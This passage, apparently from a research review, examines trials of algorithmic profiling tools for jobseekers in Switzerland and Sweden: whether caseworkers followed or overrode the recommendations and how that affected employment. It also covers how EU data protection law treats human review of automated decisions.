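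A lottery gave 146 advisors, with 18,713 clients, access to SAPS and left 137 advisors, with 16,677 clients, without it. (The summary *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, mistakenly gives the client numbers as numbers of caseworkers.) The lottery excluded advisors who had said beforehand that they didn't want to take part, so those in the trial were relatively willing at the start.

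The researchers chose not to randomize by jobseeker because they feared that an advisor who saw predictions for some clients would apply what she had learned to the others, which would make the comparison less clear.

### How much advisors used it

Advisors had to open a web page to see a prediction, and the system recorded every visit. They looked at least once for 37% of the jobseekers in their group. Of the 142 advisors with access who had clients, 21 never looked at a prediction, while the advisor who looked most often did so for 83% of her clients. Advisors in Geneva opened almost no predictions, and the researchers left its two offices out of most of the analysis. Interest also declined over time.

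The researchers then counted how often the first programme an advisor assigned within 90 days was the one SAPS rated highest. Assigning nothing counted as choosing "no programme". SAPS also calculated predictions for the other group but showed them to no one, so the researchers could do the same count there.

| | Advisors with access | Advisors without access |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the top-rated option | 12% | 12% |
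| Chose any of the best-rated options | 29% | 29% |

Advisors with access to the tool departed from 88% of its top recommendations, and advisors who never saw the recommendations also made choices that differed from 88% of them. Nearly all of this disagreement would have occurred without the tool, so a high departure rate in an override log would not be evidence that advisors had reviewed the recommendations.

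Behncke and colleagues accounted for unopened predictions, assuming they had no effect, and found no significant effect of opening one overall. The unopened predictions are also unlikely to have hidden a large effect. If opening a prediction made an advisor 10 percentage points more likely to choose the top option, then with 37% of predictions opened, the rate for the whole group would rise by 3.7 points, to nearly 16%. A gap of that size should have been visible among more than 30,000 jobseekers.

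Advisors' choices also differed from SAPS's recommendations, so following them would have required a change. In the Bern region, SAPS rated "no programme" highest for about 10% of jobseekers, while advisors initially assigned no programme to 65%. In Zurich, SAPS rated a language course highest for 32%, but fewer than 5% got one as their first programme.

Practical limits may partly explain why advisors in Zurich departed from the recommendations. If they had followed every top recommendation, Zurich would have needed about seven times as many places on language courses. The rule behind SAPS assumed that places were unlimited, and its predictions didn't account for programme costs. An advisor who knew that the German course was full until March had a good reason to ignore a recommendation for it. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers treated "no programme" as an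 acceptable choice for everyone, and allowed for programmes assigned much later, the two groups were still almost identical, at 75% and 74%.

### The dilemma about discretion

Behncke and colleagues suggest that advisors either trusted their own experience more than the statistics or didn't want to back a tool that might later restrict their freedom. The download records are consistent with both explanations. They also support the researchers' concern that advisors may ignore the tool if it is optional, while making it compulsory wastes their knowledge.

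How much the service would lose by requiring advisors to follow SAPS depends on what advisors know. If they really chose programmes no better than chance, the requirement would lose little in the choice between broad types of programme. Advisors would still have to pick the particular course, since SAPS couldn't distinguish an intermediate English class from an advanced one and had no information about waiting lists.

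The researchers propose bonuses for advisors who follow the recommendations during a pilot. This makes sense as a test of whether the recommendations work, which the 2005 trial couldn't show because a tool that nobody follows has no effect on employment to measure. But a bonus for agreement would defeat the purpose of review, since an advisor who corrected a mistake would lose the bonus. A service that wants to test the advisor as well as the tool could reward her for opening the prediction and recording what she thinks of it, whatever she decides.

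### The Fribourg trial

The canton of Fribourg tried a less directive tool, the "job chances barometer". It forecast how many days a newly registered person would need to find a job, but did not recommend a programme or anything else. The aim was to spot people at risk of long-term unemployment early, so that advisors could give them more support.

At the first meeting, the advisor answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence, search methods, wage expectations and applications, and recorded her own forecast. The system combined her answers with administrative data to make a prediction for every jobseeker, but displayed it for only a random half of each advisor's cases. According to *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* (Arni and Schiprowski, 2015), the screen showed the predicted duration and a risk group next to the advisor's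 own forecast, and included a question about how realistic she thought the prediction was.

Advisors disliked the barometer, which added to their existing paperwork. They largely refused to fill in the questionnaire until supervisors made it more or less compulsory. Arni and Körtner therefore analyse only people who registered from October 2013 to February 2014, when participation had settled at about 90%. Their sample has 3,183 jobseekers and 86 advisors. Advisors saw the prediction for 1,572 of the jobseekers and not for the other 1,611.

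The 2005 researchers had rejected this design. It compares each advisor with herself, so differences between strict and lenient advisors cancel out. The worry about advisors extrapolating is smaller here, because an advisor can learn little about one person from another's forecast. Advisors' limited time may be a bigger problem. If an advisor gives an extra appointment to someone whose prediction she has seen, she may take it from someone whose prediction she hasn't. The difference between the two halves would then exaggerate the service's overall gain.

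### A forecast that predicted almost nothing

The barometer's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. The advisors' own forecasts explained 3.3%, which is better but still poor. When the barometer predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the first person's unemployment lasted about 4 days longer on average. The same gap in the advisors' forecasts corresponded to an average difference of 33 days.

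The main problem was that the team fitted the models too early. Arni and Schiprowski explain that it had to do this in early 2013, when it had observed nobody in the new data for longer than 141 days and 90% were still unemployed. The team filled in the missing durations with those of similar people from earlier years. The models looked respectable in these data, with an average error of 58 to 93 days depending on the group, but many of the durations they were trained to predict were estimates.

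One figure seems to contradict this. In about 60% of cases, the prediction was longer than the advisor's forecast when the forecast was too short, or shorter when it was too long. However, advisors' forecasts were too short by 82 days on average, and the barometer's by 65. When most forecasts are too short, a system that tends to predict longer durations will often differ from them in the right direction. Even showing 300 days for every jobseeker would do this, without distinguishing between them at all.

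Advisors judged 66% of the predictions realistic, so they evidently couldn't see how weak the tool was from the individual numbers.

### More meetings for people with good predictions

The researchers looked at four things an advisor can do: assign a programme, impose a sanction, set the number of applications a person must send each month, and hold a second meeting within 30 days of the first. Showing the prediction hardly affected the first three. On average, it changed the share of people assigned to a programme by 0.2 percentage points, the share sanctioned by 0.5 points, and the number of required applications by 0.02 a month.

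Early second meetings did change, as the table shows. Its figures are sums of the paper's estimates, in percentage points, and compare cases where the advisor saw the prediction with cases where she didn't.

| Predicted unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | In work within 3 months | In work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
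| Over 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

So the extra attention went to people with good predictions, the opposite of what the canton wanted. This also went against official guidelines, which recommended a meeting at least every two months for people who were easy to place and once or twice a month for most of the others.

People with short predictions then found work sooner. The three-month effect for this group differs significantly from the effect for the middle group. Arni and Körtner also describe a gain at 12 months, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that some people got jobs earlier but might have found them within the year anyway. The jobs they found were no worse. Over the next two years, they earned about as much as comparable people whose predictions stayed hidden, and returned to the employment office about as often.

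It is harder to establish what advisors came to believe, because only 1,174 cases (37%) had both an initial forecast and a later one. The later forecast usually came about three months into unemployment, when the advisor had already watched the person search and the prediction on the screen was no longer new information. The finding that jobseekers with short predictions became willing to accept somewhat lower wages also rests only on these 1,174 cases, and the estimates are imprecise.

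The barometer was too inaccurate to identify easy cases, so the results don't show that advisors put their effort into them. In the half where advisors saw no predictions, people with short predictions were no more likely to have a job after three months than people with medium ones. The advisors' own forecasts did help predict who would find work. Among people in that half with medium predictions, those whom advisors expected to leave within 90 days were about 8 percentage points more likely to have a job after three months than those given medium forecasts by their advisors.

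The barometer in effect assigned favourable labels almost at random, and people who received one got an earlier meeting and found work faster. This makes it more credible that the advisors' response caused the faster exits. It also means nobody knows what would have happened with an accurate tool, which might have directed those meetings to people who were about to find work without them.

### A prediction as a benchmark

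Arni and Körtner explain the pattern by what a supervisor can infer about the advisor. Suppose the cook is still unemployed after five months. Without a prediction, her advisor can say that cooks over 50 have a hard time finding work, and the supervisor has little evidence to dispute this. If the system had predicted 60 days, the supervisor may wonder what the advisor did wrong. A prediction of 240 days would not raise that question. A favourable prediction therefore makes it easier to blame the advisor, who can protect herself by making sure that these clients leave unemployment on time.

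In their model, effort e runs from 0 to 1 and shortens expected unemployment by that share, so e = 0.25 turns 80 expected days into 60. The advisor's expectation before any extra effort, once she has weighed the prediction p against her own forecast, is b days. Her payoff is

−αb(1 − e) − (β/2)e² − γ·[1 if b(1 − e) > κp, otherwise 0]

The first term penalizes a long spell of unemployment, the second penalizes the advisor's effort, and the third is the blame, γ, that she incurs if she expects the case to overrun the supervisor's benchmark, κp. When κ = 1, the benchmark equals the prediction.

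If there were no blame, her best effort would be αb/β. This increases with b, so the people with the worst prospects would get the most help, as the canton intended. To escape blame, though, she needs an effort of at least

1 − κp/b

which is higher the shorter the prediction. The following example assumes that she gives her own forecast a weight of 0.8, that κ = 1 and α/β = 0.001, and that the blame is worth 0.05β.

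| Prediction (days) | Her own forecast | Expectation b | Effort without blame | Effort needed to escape blame | Effort she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 235 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 240 | 190 | 200 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

With a prediction of 60 days and her own forecast of 85, the advisor raises her effort from 0.08 to 0.25, because this leaves her only about 0.014β worse off, which is less than the blame. When her forecast is 235 days, raising her effort from 0.20 to 0.70 would leave her 0.125β worse off, so she would rather take the blame. With a prediction of 240 days, she avoids blame without any extra effort. The person with the best prospects therefore gets the most effort, although the advisor's preferences and the formal rules have not changed.

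Arni and Körtner also work out a version in which the length of unemployment depends partly on luck, so effort only lowers the chance that it exceeds the benchmark. Effort again brings the most benefit when the benchmark is demanding but within reach, which should be when the prediction and the advisor's own forecast are both short.

The data partly fit the model. When the prediction and the advisor's own forecast were both 90 days or less, showing her the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points (a sum of the paper's estimates). When the prediction was short but she had forecast 91 to 180 days, the effect was zero, and when she had forecast more than 180 days, it was about 6 points. Under the model, we would expect the effect to shrink steadily as her forecast got longer. These groups are small, though, and the difference between zero and 6 may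 well be noise.

The bigger gap in the argument is the model's assumption that supervisors see the predictions and use them to judge advisors, which the researchers didn't measure. The assumption has some indirect support. Switzerland rates its offices on an index in which the number of daily benefits paid counts for half and long-term unemployment for a fifth. In a 2013 survey by Kaltenborn and Kaps, which Arni and Körtner cite, 23% of advisors had written targets linked to the index, and for another 57%, supervisors discussed the figures without setting targets. Most supervisors checked the index at least monthly. So advisors had reason to expect questions about slow cases, but it is unknown whether anyone ever asked them why a jobseeker was still registered after the barometer had predicted 60 days.

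### Other explanations

The Fribourg results count strongly against the rival explanation that advisors had a general habit of cream-skimming, or favouring easy-to-place clients, which bonuses encouraged in Poland. When advisors saw no prediction, they didn't hold earlier second meetings with people they expected to leave soon, even though their own forecasts were better than the barometer's and could have been used to pick out easy cases.

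It doesn't quite rule out a narrower version. An advisor may hesitate to base an appointment on her own hunch alone, but do so once a second opinion agrees with it. Arni and Körtner did not record how certain advisors were, so they can't test this. Nor do they know whom advisors thought a meeting would help most. If an advisor believes a second meeting helps most when someone is close to finding work, a prediction of short unemployment would lead her to schedule one even if she gave no thought to her supervisor.

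Self-protection doesn't explain well why advisors in Fribourg followed the system. Albright found that bail judges follow an algorithm's recommendation because it shields them if the defendant reoffends, and McLaughlin and Spiess analyse a similar case in which departing from a recommendation has a downside in itself. But the Fribourg barometer didn't recommend any action, so an advisor couldn't defend a decision by saying she had followed its advice, and a favourable forecast took away her excuse if the person stayed unemployed. If she had treated a gloomy forecast as an unspoken instruction to do more, the people predicted to stay unemployed for long should have got the extra meetings.

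A trial could test the blame explanation. The service would show advisors every prediction but let supervisors see only a random half, and it would tell advisors which half. If advisors held the extra meetings mainly in cases where supervisors could see the prediction, they were protecting themselves. If the extra meetings were equally common in both halves, the explanation must lie in how advisors think about their clients.

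### Influence without an override

In Fribourg, advisors had nothing to override, but some people saw their advisor weeks earlier because of a prediction that was close to meaningless. An auditor who checked only programme assignments and sanctions might reasonably have concluded that the barometer had no influence, because those were much the same with and without the predictions.

The same could happen in a service that does make recommendations. The system might assign two cooks to independent search, and their advisor might agree both times. The cook with a predicted duration of 60 days gets another appointment in three weeks, while the one with a prediction of 170 days waits two months. The log shows two accepted recommendations, so to detect the difference, the service would have to record when advisors see people and randomly withhold some predictions. It could then compare how appointment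 timing varies with predicted duration when advisors see the prediction and when they don't.

Supervision also affects whom advisors help. If supervisors ask mainly about clients who were predicted to find work quickly but haven't, advisors will look after those clients. Supervisors could instead ask what advisors have done for people predicted to be unemployed for a long time, whom the canton wanted advisors to focus on. But with predictions as weak as Fribourg's, this would only direct the extra help to a different set of people chosen almost at random.

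The advisor supplies some of the answers the system uses to calculate its forecast. Arni and Schiprowski found that, with few exceptions, advisors filled in the questionnaire seriously during the pilot. But if the blame explanation is right, an advisor might start adjusting her answers in a permanent system, as some Polish advisors did. Rating her clients' motivation a little lower would get her longer predictions and fewer awkward questions.

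## Whether overrides improve employment: evidence from Sweden

The two Swiss trials do not establish whether overriding a recommendation helps jobseekers. Swedish records from 2022 provide stronger evidence. Rambjer linked 130,705 decisions by 892 advisors to payroll data and estimated what would have happened if the advisors had always followed the tool. Overriding seems to have reduced the number of jobseekers who found work in the short run.

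The study is an October 2025 working paper that became the first paper of a doctoral thesis. Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026) summarises it without qualification as finding that departing from the recommendations made targeting less accurate and lowered employment. The paper's own conclusions are more tentative, and its text and tables disagree in a few places.

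The study covers only central offices, where the booking system allocated jobseekers to advisors almost at random. Jobseekers' age, schooling and occupation were practically unrelated to how often their advisor overrode the tool, as expected with random allocation. Rambjer also left out people under 25 and some of the previously long-term unemployed. Half of the decisions concerned people who had been registered for 13 days or less, so the findings are mostly about new and fairly employable jobseekers.

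### Which recommendations advisors overrode

The overall override rate of 13.5% conceals a large difference. Advisors overrode 9.3% of recommendations for independent search and 53.7% of recommendations for a programme. The full breakdown comes from a slightly larger version of the sample:

| Tool's recommendation | Advisor chose independent search | Advisor chose a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 10,953 |
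| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 4,270 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 1,443 |

Advisors rarely overrode a recommendation of independent search, but the tool made that recommendation so often that these cases accounted for most of the overrides. About six in ten overrides moved someone into a programme. The programme was always intensive support, because moving anyone to job search assistance required a committee's approval. Some of these overrides were really referrals to a local office for a second opinion.

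The records don't directly show the advisor's decision. When the tool recommended job search assistance, advisors had to give a reason for departing from it, and Rambjer used these reasons to identify overrides. In the other cases, she looked at whether a programme began within three months or the advisor referred the person to a local office. Suppose the cook's advisor agrees that she needs a training course, but the course starts in four months. Rambjer counts this as an override, as she does if the cook refuses the course or finds a job before it starts. An advisor may also leave someone to search alone, then put him on a course ten weeks later because he is still unemployed. This can look as if the advisor overrode the tool on the first day. The override rate for intensive support, nearly three-quarters, probably includes many such delays and refusals.

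Advisors agreed with the tool in 86.5% of cases. Calculating from the table, they would have agreed in about 80% of cases even if they had ignored the tool and picked the same number of people for programmes at random, because both the advisors and the tool left most people to search alone. The agreement rate therefore doesn't by itself show that advisors usually followed the tool.

Near the cutoff, the recommendation had no visible effect on advisors' decisions. As the score crosses the cutoff, the share of people recommended for independent search jumps from 0 to about 95%, but the share whom advisors actually left to search alone rises smoothly. Just below the cutoff, advisors overrode about 70% of recommendations. They couldn't see the score, so they must have been responding to characteristics of the jobseeker that correlate with it. This is hard to reconcile with automation bias, at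 least for borderline cases, though delays and refusals may have obscured an effect.

### Estimating what the tool would have achieved

The first comparison is how well advisors and the tool identified people who could find work on their own. A programme place does the most for those in greatest need if it goes to someone who would otherwise stay unemployed, so the people left to search alone should be those most likely to find work.

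This is easy to measure for the advisors by counting how many of the people they left to search alone had a full-time job within six months. It is harder for the tool because of the selective labels problem: the tool would have left some people to search alone whom advisors sent to programmes, and there is no record of whether those people would have found work without one.

Rambjer gets round it with a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed to study bail judges:

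1. Take only the jobseekers whose score is above some threshold, say 0.5. These are the people the tool would leave to search alone if its cutoff were there.
2. For each advisor, calculate what share of these people she left to search alone, and how many of those found work.
3. Draw a straight line through the advisors' results and extend it to an imaginary advisor who leaves all of them to search alone.

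Suppose advisors who leave 80% of this group to search alone see 62% of those people find work, and advisors who leave 90% see 60%. Extending the line through these two points gives 58% for an advisor who leaves everyone to search alone. Because the booking system assigns jobseekers to advisors almost at random, 58% is an estimate of how many in the whole group would find work if they all searched alone, including those who went to programmes. Repeating this at many cutoffs gives the tool's result across the full range.

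The comparison has to hold the share constant, since an advisor who leaves only the most promising half to search alone will see a high employment rate whatever her skill. So each advisor competes with a version of the tool that leaves the same share of people to search alone as she does:

gap = (advisor's employment rate) − (tool's employment rate at the same share)

Only 20% of advisors had a positive gap, and the average gap was −1.3 percentage points. For every 1,000 people whom advisors left to search alone, about 13 fewer found full-time work than if the tool had picked which 1,000 to leave.

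The tool would have done even better without the cutoffs that varied with time unemployed. Fewer than 5% of advisors did better than a ranking by the raw score, and on average advisors did 2.2 points worse. The service's cutoff rule shifted places from newer jobseekers with worse prospects to people who had been registered for longer.

The paper contradicts itself on how advisors compare with a random choice. Their employment rate is 0.5 percentage points lower than a random choice's in the text, but 0.5 points higher in the table. The table must be right, since it also shows 71% of advisors beating a random choice. The other figures support it too: if the tool beats a random choice by 1.8 points and advisors trail the tool by 1.3, advisors are 0.5 points ahead of a random choice.

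All these gaps are small partly because even a perfect forecaster would have beaten random assignment by only 8 points. About 55.6% of jobseekers would have found full-time work within six months on their own. If the forecaster put 12.6% of people into programmes, as the advisors did, and chose only people who would not have found such work on their own, the rate among the rest would be 55.6 / 0.874, or 63.6%. The tool beat random assignment by 1.8 points and the advisors by 0.5.

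How far to trust the 1.3 points depends on the straight line. Advisors left between 71% and 97% of their jobseekers to search alone, so the line doesn't run far beyond the data. Rambjer also tried doing without it, by assuming first that everyone with an unknown outcome would have failed to find work and then that everyone would have succeeded. The resulting range was wide enough to include both the tool's estimated result and the advisors' own, so it settles nothing. (The paper also claims that the exercise rules out an improvement by the advisors, which is difficult to reconcile with that.)

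Errors in guessing what advisors decided are unlikely to explain the shortfall. A jobseeker who finds work before her course begins is counted as if her advisor had left her to search alone, which raises the employment rate credited to the advisor.

### What an extra override did to employment

Being worse at identifying people in need doesn't necessarily reduce employment. Suppose an advisor passes over Anna, who is at higher risk but would gain little from a course, and sends Bo, who is at lower risk but would gain a lot. Her targeting looks poor on the measure above, but total employment goes up. The tool predicted only risk, so the advisors' best chance of improving on it was to judge who would benefit most.

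Rambjer tests it by comparing advisors who override often with advisors who seldom do. For each jobseeker she estimates

chance of employment = β₀ + β₁·(advisor's override rate) + β₂·(share of the advisor's cases in which the tool advised independent search)

and calculates the override rate from the advisor's other cases only. Otherwise a jobseeker who found work before starting a course would affect both sides of the equation. The last term allows for advisors who by chance got jobseekers with better or worse recommendations.

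For full-time employment within six months, β₁ is −0.105. In the earlier example, the colleague who overrides 20 recommendations in 100 would have about one fewer person in full-time work than the advisor who overrides 10. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowers employment by 0.105 × 0.135, or 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.4 points.

At 12 months β₁ is −0.055 and no longer statistically significant. However, the data cover fewer than half as many decisions, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.7, so the loss may have persisted. Earnings suggest that the delay did cost people money. Over the first 12 months, the average override rate was associated with a loss of about 5,300 kronor per jobseeker, or 3%, although this result is only just significant, and is not significant without the last term in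 the equation.

The estimated loss of 1.4 points may be too low. An advisor's measured override rate is partly due to chance, because she sees a limited number of people and some of her "overrides" only reflect waiting lists. When an advisor's rate among her other cases was 10 points higher, the next jobseeker was only about 4 points more likely to get an override. Correcting for this (0.105 / 0.424) gives roughly 25 fewer jobs for every 100 overrides instead of 10, and a loss of more than 3 points at the average override rate.

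Both versions assume that every override has the same effect, which is surely wrong. Nearly any advisor will override when a jobseeker has a signed contract, so frequent and reluctant overriders differ in how they handle doubtful cases. The comparison therefore mainly reflects the effect of overrides in doubtful cases. It is decent evidence that Swedish advisors would have done better to override somewhat less, but much weaker evidence that they should never have overridden, since that would also have ruled out the overrides nearly every advisor would make.

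The estimate also depends on the assumption that advisors affect jobseekers only through these decisions. This is more plausible in Sweden than in most places, because private firms do the coaching and a separate unit does the monitoring. Advisors could still differ in how often they contacted people. They could also differ in how well they chose among programmes, but this skill was almost unrelated to how often they overrode recommendations.

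### Whether six months is too soon

People on a course have less time to look for work. Economists call this the lock-in effect, and it means a good programme can lower employment at first and raise it later. Since most overrides put people into programmes, measuring employment after six months may make advisors' decisions look bad even when they would raise employment in the second year.

Rambjer has two replies. Excluding everyone who was still in a programme at six months only shrinks β₁ from −0.105 to −0.087. And when she splits the loss by cause, most of it comes from whom advisors chose for programmes rather than from their filling more places. Neither reply accounts for people who left a course in month five and had only just started applying for jobs again at six months.

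She also tried to estimate the effects of overrides into and out of programmes separately. Moving someone into a programme against the tool's advice seemed to lower their chance of having work within six months by 16 percentage points, and taking someone out seemed to raise it by 12. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The estimates are consistent with the damage coming from overrides into programmes, but a lock-in effect would explain them equally well.

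A longer follow-up could give different results. A research review in Arbetsförmedlingen's *Insatser som leder till jobb* concludes that most Swedish and foreign evaluations find that labour market programmes help participants, for example with long-term employment. Rambjer could follow some jobseekers for 17 months. The estimates were negative from the third month on, but most were too imprecise to be strong evidence.

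### The reasons advisors gave

Most advisors who overrode a recommendation for job search assistance typed their reasons in their own words, and Rambjer read and sorted these reasons by hand. For people left to search alone after an override, she compared the share who found full-time work within six months to the average of 55.6%.

| Stated reason | People | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
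| Has some work already, or a job about to start | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| High chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already getting help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Jobseeker declined | 195 | −32.0 points |

Advisors added the most when they had learned a definite fact about the jobseeker. About 79% of the people who had a job or expected one soon were soon in full-time work, although the tool had classified them as needing help. Advisors can use a fact like a job's start date without special insight, but they have to ask for it.

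The advisors' own judgement that a person had good prospects was also informative, though much less so. Of these people, 62% found work, even though they had usually been unemployed for at least half a year, which tends to make work harder to find. Follow-up meetings are longer than first meetings, and the advisor can see how the search has gone so far, so her judgement may have been better at these meetings than on day 13.

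People who turned the programme down did very badly, with fewer than one in four in full-time work. This shows that they needed help, but not that advisors should have overruled them, because a course they didn't want might not have helped.

The other two groups were ineligible under the service's guidelines. Transition organisations, which employers and unions run jointly, already advise people who have lost their jobs. Someone on a company's board may be running a business without taking a salary, and would then appear out of work in payroll data.

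Rambjer concludes that poor forecasting can't account for all the losses. If it did, she argues, people advisors singled out for good prospects would have done worse than a random pick, but they did better. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster can easily do better than chance but worse than the tool, as the advisors did overall. The evidence is also shaky, because a second table lists only 69 such cases instead of 502, with employment rates of 35% and 56% for two groups of advisors. That table's rates are lower throughout, so it probably defines employment differently, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

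The conclusion is still right, for the simpler reason that more than a third of the overrides in the table weren't forecasts. In these cases the advisor applied an eligibility rule or accepted a refusal, and either can leave a person with poor prospects to search alone even if the advisor forecast those prospects accurately. Forecasting risk is also a different skill from judging what a course will achieve. Advisors may have given places to people they expected to benefit, but overrated the programmes. Rambjer thinks this likely, but advisors gave reasons for fewer than one override in five, and for none of the ones that most need explaining, those that moved people from independent search into programmes.

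### The advisors who beat the tool

Knowing what the successful fifth of advisors did differently would help. After six months, the share of their jobseekers in full-time work was 5.2 percentage points higher than among other advisors' jobseekers, but much of this gap follows from how Rambjer selected them. They were chosen because so many of the people they left to search alone found work, and those people made up nearly nine-tenths of their cases. An advisor who was merely lucky would end up in the same group. Sorting advisors by half of their cases and comparing outcomes in the other half would remove the effect of luck.

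These advisors overrode the tool slightly less often than the others, in 12.2% of cases against 13.9%. The direction of their overrides differed more. They moved 5.2% of all their jobseekers into programmes against the tool's advice, compared with 9.2% for the other advisors, and moved 6.7% out, compared with 4.8%. This again suggests that the overrides into programmes are the harmful ones.

These advisors had about the same caseloads and pay as the rest, and they were not significantly more experienced (8.4 years against 7.5). In 2013, experienced Swedish advisors relied on an earlier tool less than newcomers did. This evidence suggests that advisors become more confident in their own judgment with experience, but not much more accurate.

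### Immigrants and natives

The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Advisors narrowed the gap a great deal, almost entirely by giving places to more natives:

| Share sent to a programme | Tool | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Some gap is expected, because immigrants were less likely to find work on their own. Rambjer calls an allocation fair if the share of each group that gets a programme is inversely proportional to that group's chance of finding work alone. If 60% of natives and 50% of immigrants would find work alone, which is roughly the ratio her figures imply, immigrants should get programmes 1.2 times as often as natives. The tool recommended programmes for immigrants 2.4 times as often, while the advisors' ratio was 1.2. By this standard, the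 advisors corrected a large bias against natives but introduced a smaller one against women.

The standard is debatable because the tool gives programmes only to people at the bottom of the ranking. A modest difference between two groups' average scores becomes a large difference in the share of each group that falls that low. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, an average difference of half a standard deviation is enough to produce rates of 6.6% and 16.1%, even if every score is correct. So the ratio of 2.4 doesn't prove that the tool misjudged immigrants, though it may have, given how heavily it relied on postcode data, including the share of residents with non-European citizenship.

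The correction seems to have hurt natives' employment. Among them, the average override rate lowered full-time employment at six months by 1.6 percentage points (0.121 × 0.135). For immigrants, the estimate was about half as large and not significant, and Rambjer concludes that overriding left their employment unchanged. But the immigrant sample is a third the size of the native one, and the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that the groups differed. The figures do support the conclusion that the extra places for natives brought them no jobs within six months. Equal access to a programme is worth having if the programme helps, which this one apparently did not do over this period.

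### Child protection, bail and hiring

The American child-protection trial seems to support the opposite conclusion, since staff who could see a risk score probably did better than the score alone would have. The estimated benefit to children is still changing. Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* reported a 29% fall in injuries, based on an earlier version of the study, but the current version estimates 21%.

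The two studies measure different things, though. The trial randomly assigned which teams saw the score. In Sweden, every advisor saw the recommendation, and the study compared their decisions with always following it. A tool can improve on unaided staff even if their overrides make its results worse. The studies conflict on whether staff and tool together do better than the tool alone, and both rely on estimates for that comparison.

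If the difference is real, the working conditions might explain it. Grimon and Mills describe teams of about five who met every weekday morning. One member looked up records while another wrote down the main points for everyone to see. The teams had a new report from the caller, which the algorithm did not use. The score came from child-welfare records they could have looked up anyway, and it seems to have saved them that effort. When they had the score, their notes focused more on family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the team had said it was unsure.

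Swedish advisors worked alone and met jobseekers remotely, without knowing them beforehand. The tool showed them only a category, so they could not focus their scrutiny on the cases where its predictions were least certain.

The teams may also have found it easier to judge who would benefit. A worker who learns that a violent partner has just moved in has a fair idea of what a visit could achieve, whereas even researchers with data on thousands of cases disagree about whether a course will get a cook back to work.

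Bail judges and hiring managers look more like the Swedish advisors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges' overrides on average made bail decisions less accurate. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who more often went against recommendations based on a job test ended up with worse recruits. In both settings one person decided and the task was mostly forecasting, so a human was less likely than in an employment service to be right for reasons the algorithm ignored. But results for bail vary. In Dane County, the tool alone would have made more errors than the judge.

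Sweden changed several of these conditions at once when it replaced the tool in April 2023. Advisors got the more accurate model and its list of factors, and they can now override in any direction without a committee. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to find, so the same overrides would now do more harm, unless the list of factors helps advisors choose them better. Rambjer plans to add later decisions to the data, but comparing the years before and after the change won't separate the effect of the model from that of the list, because everyone got both in the same month.

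## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Swedish advisors overrode more than one in eight recommendations, and employment probably fell as a result. Those overrides would still count in the service's favour under European data protection law, because its main rule on automated decisions depends on whether a person or a machine decided, not on how good the decision was. This rule is close to the influence test, the easiest of the three tests of review.

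### Article 22 and scores that count as decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This processing includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as any automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so the rule can cover vacancy matching too. The rule exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employment service that wanted to automate its decisions would normally need a law authorising it to do so.

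The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could simply have an official click "accept". Regulators have tried to close it. Green quotes guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under this guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. The UK regulator likewise warned that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely rubber-stamped it.

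Authority is fairly easy to check, since the service's rules state who may change a result. Competence is harder to check, because a new advisor may have completed the training and know the software well but not know which forecasts tend to be wrong. Green found that none of the policies calling for "meaningful" oversight defined it precisely.

The vagueness of this word matters because human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 and removes the special safeguards for automated decisions. If an advisor glances at the computer's recommendation about the cook for ten seconds and a court accepts this as involvement, the cook has fewer rights than if the computer had decided alone.

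The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decides on the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

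The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how it worked. This argument is weaker for an employment service, where one organisation produces the score and makes the decision, so it could explain both.

The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be or how to measure it. Counting how often decisions agree with scores can mislead, as the Swiss trial of 2005 showed, because advisors may reach the same view without the score. Suppose a tool puts 100 jobseekers in its lowest group, and advisors who see the result leave 95 of them there. If advisors who hadn't seen it would have put 93 of them there, the score had little influence. If they would have put only 60 there, the score changed the outcome for about a third of them.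 A service can test this by hiding some scores at random, but the Court did not require it to.

### Austria's three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016. A pilot started at the end of 2018, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and all advisors were to use the system from 1 January 2021.

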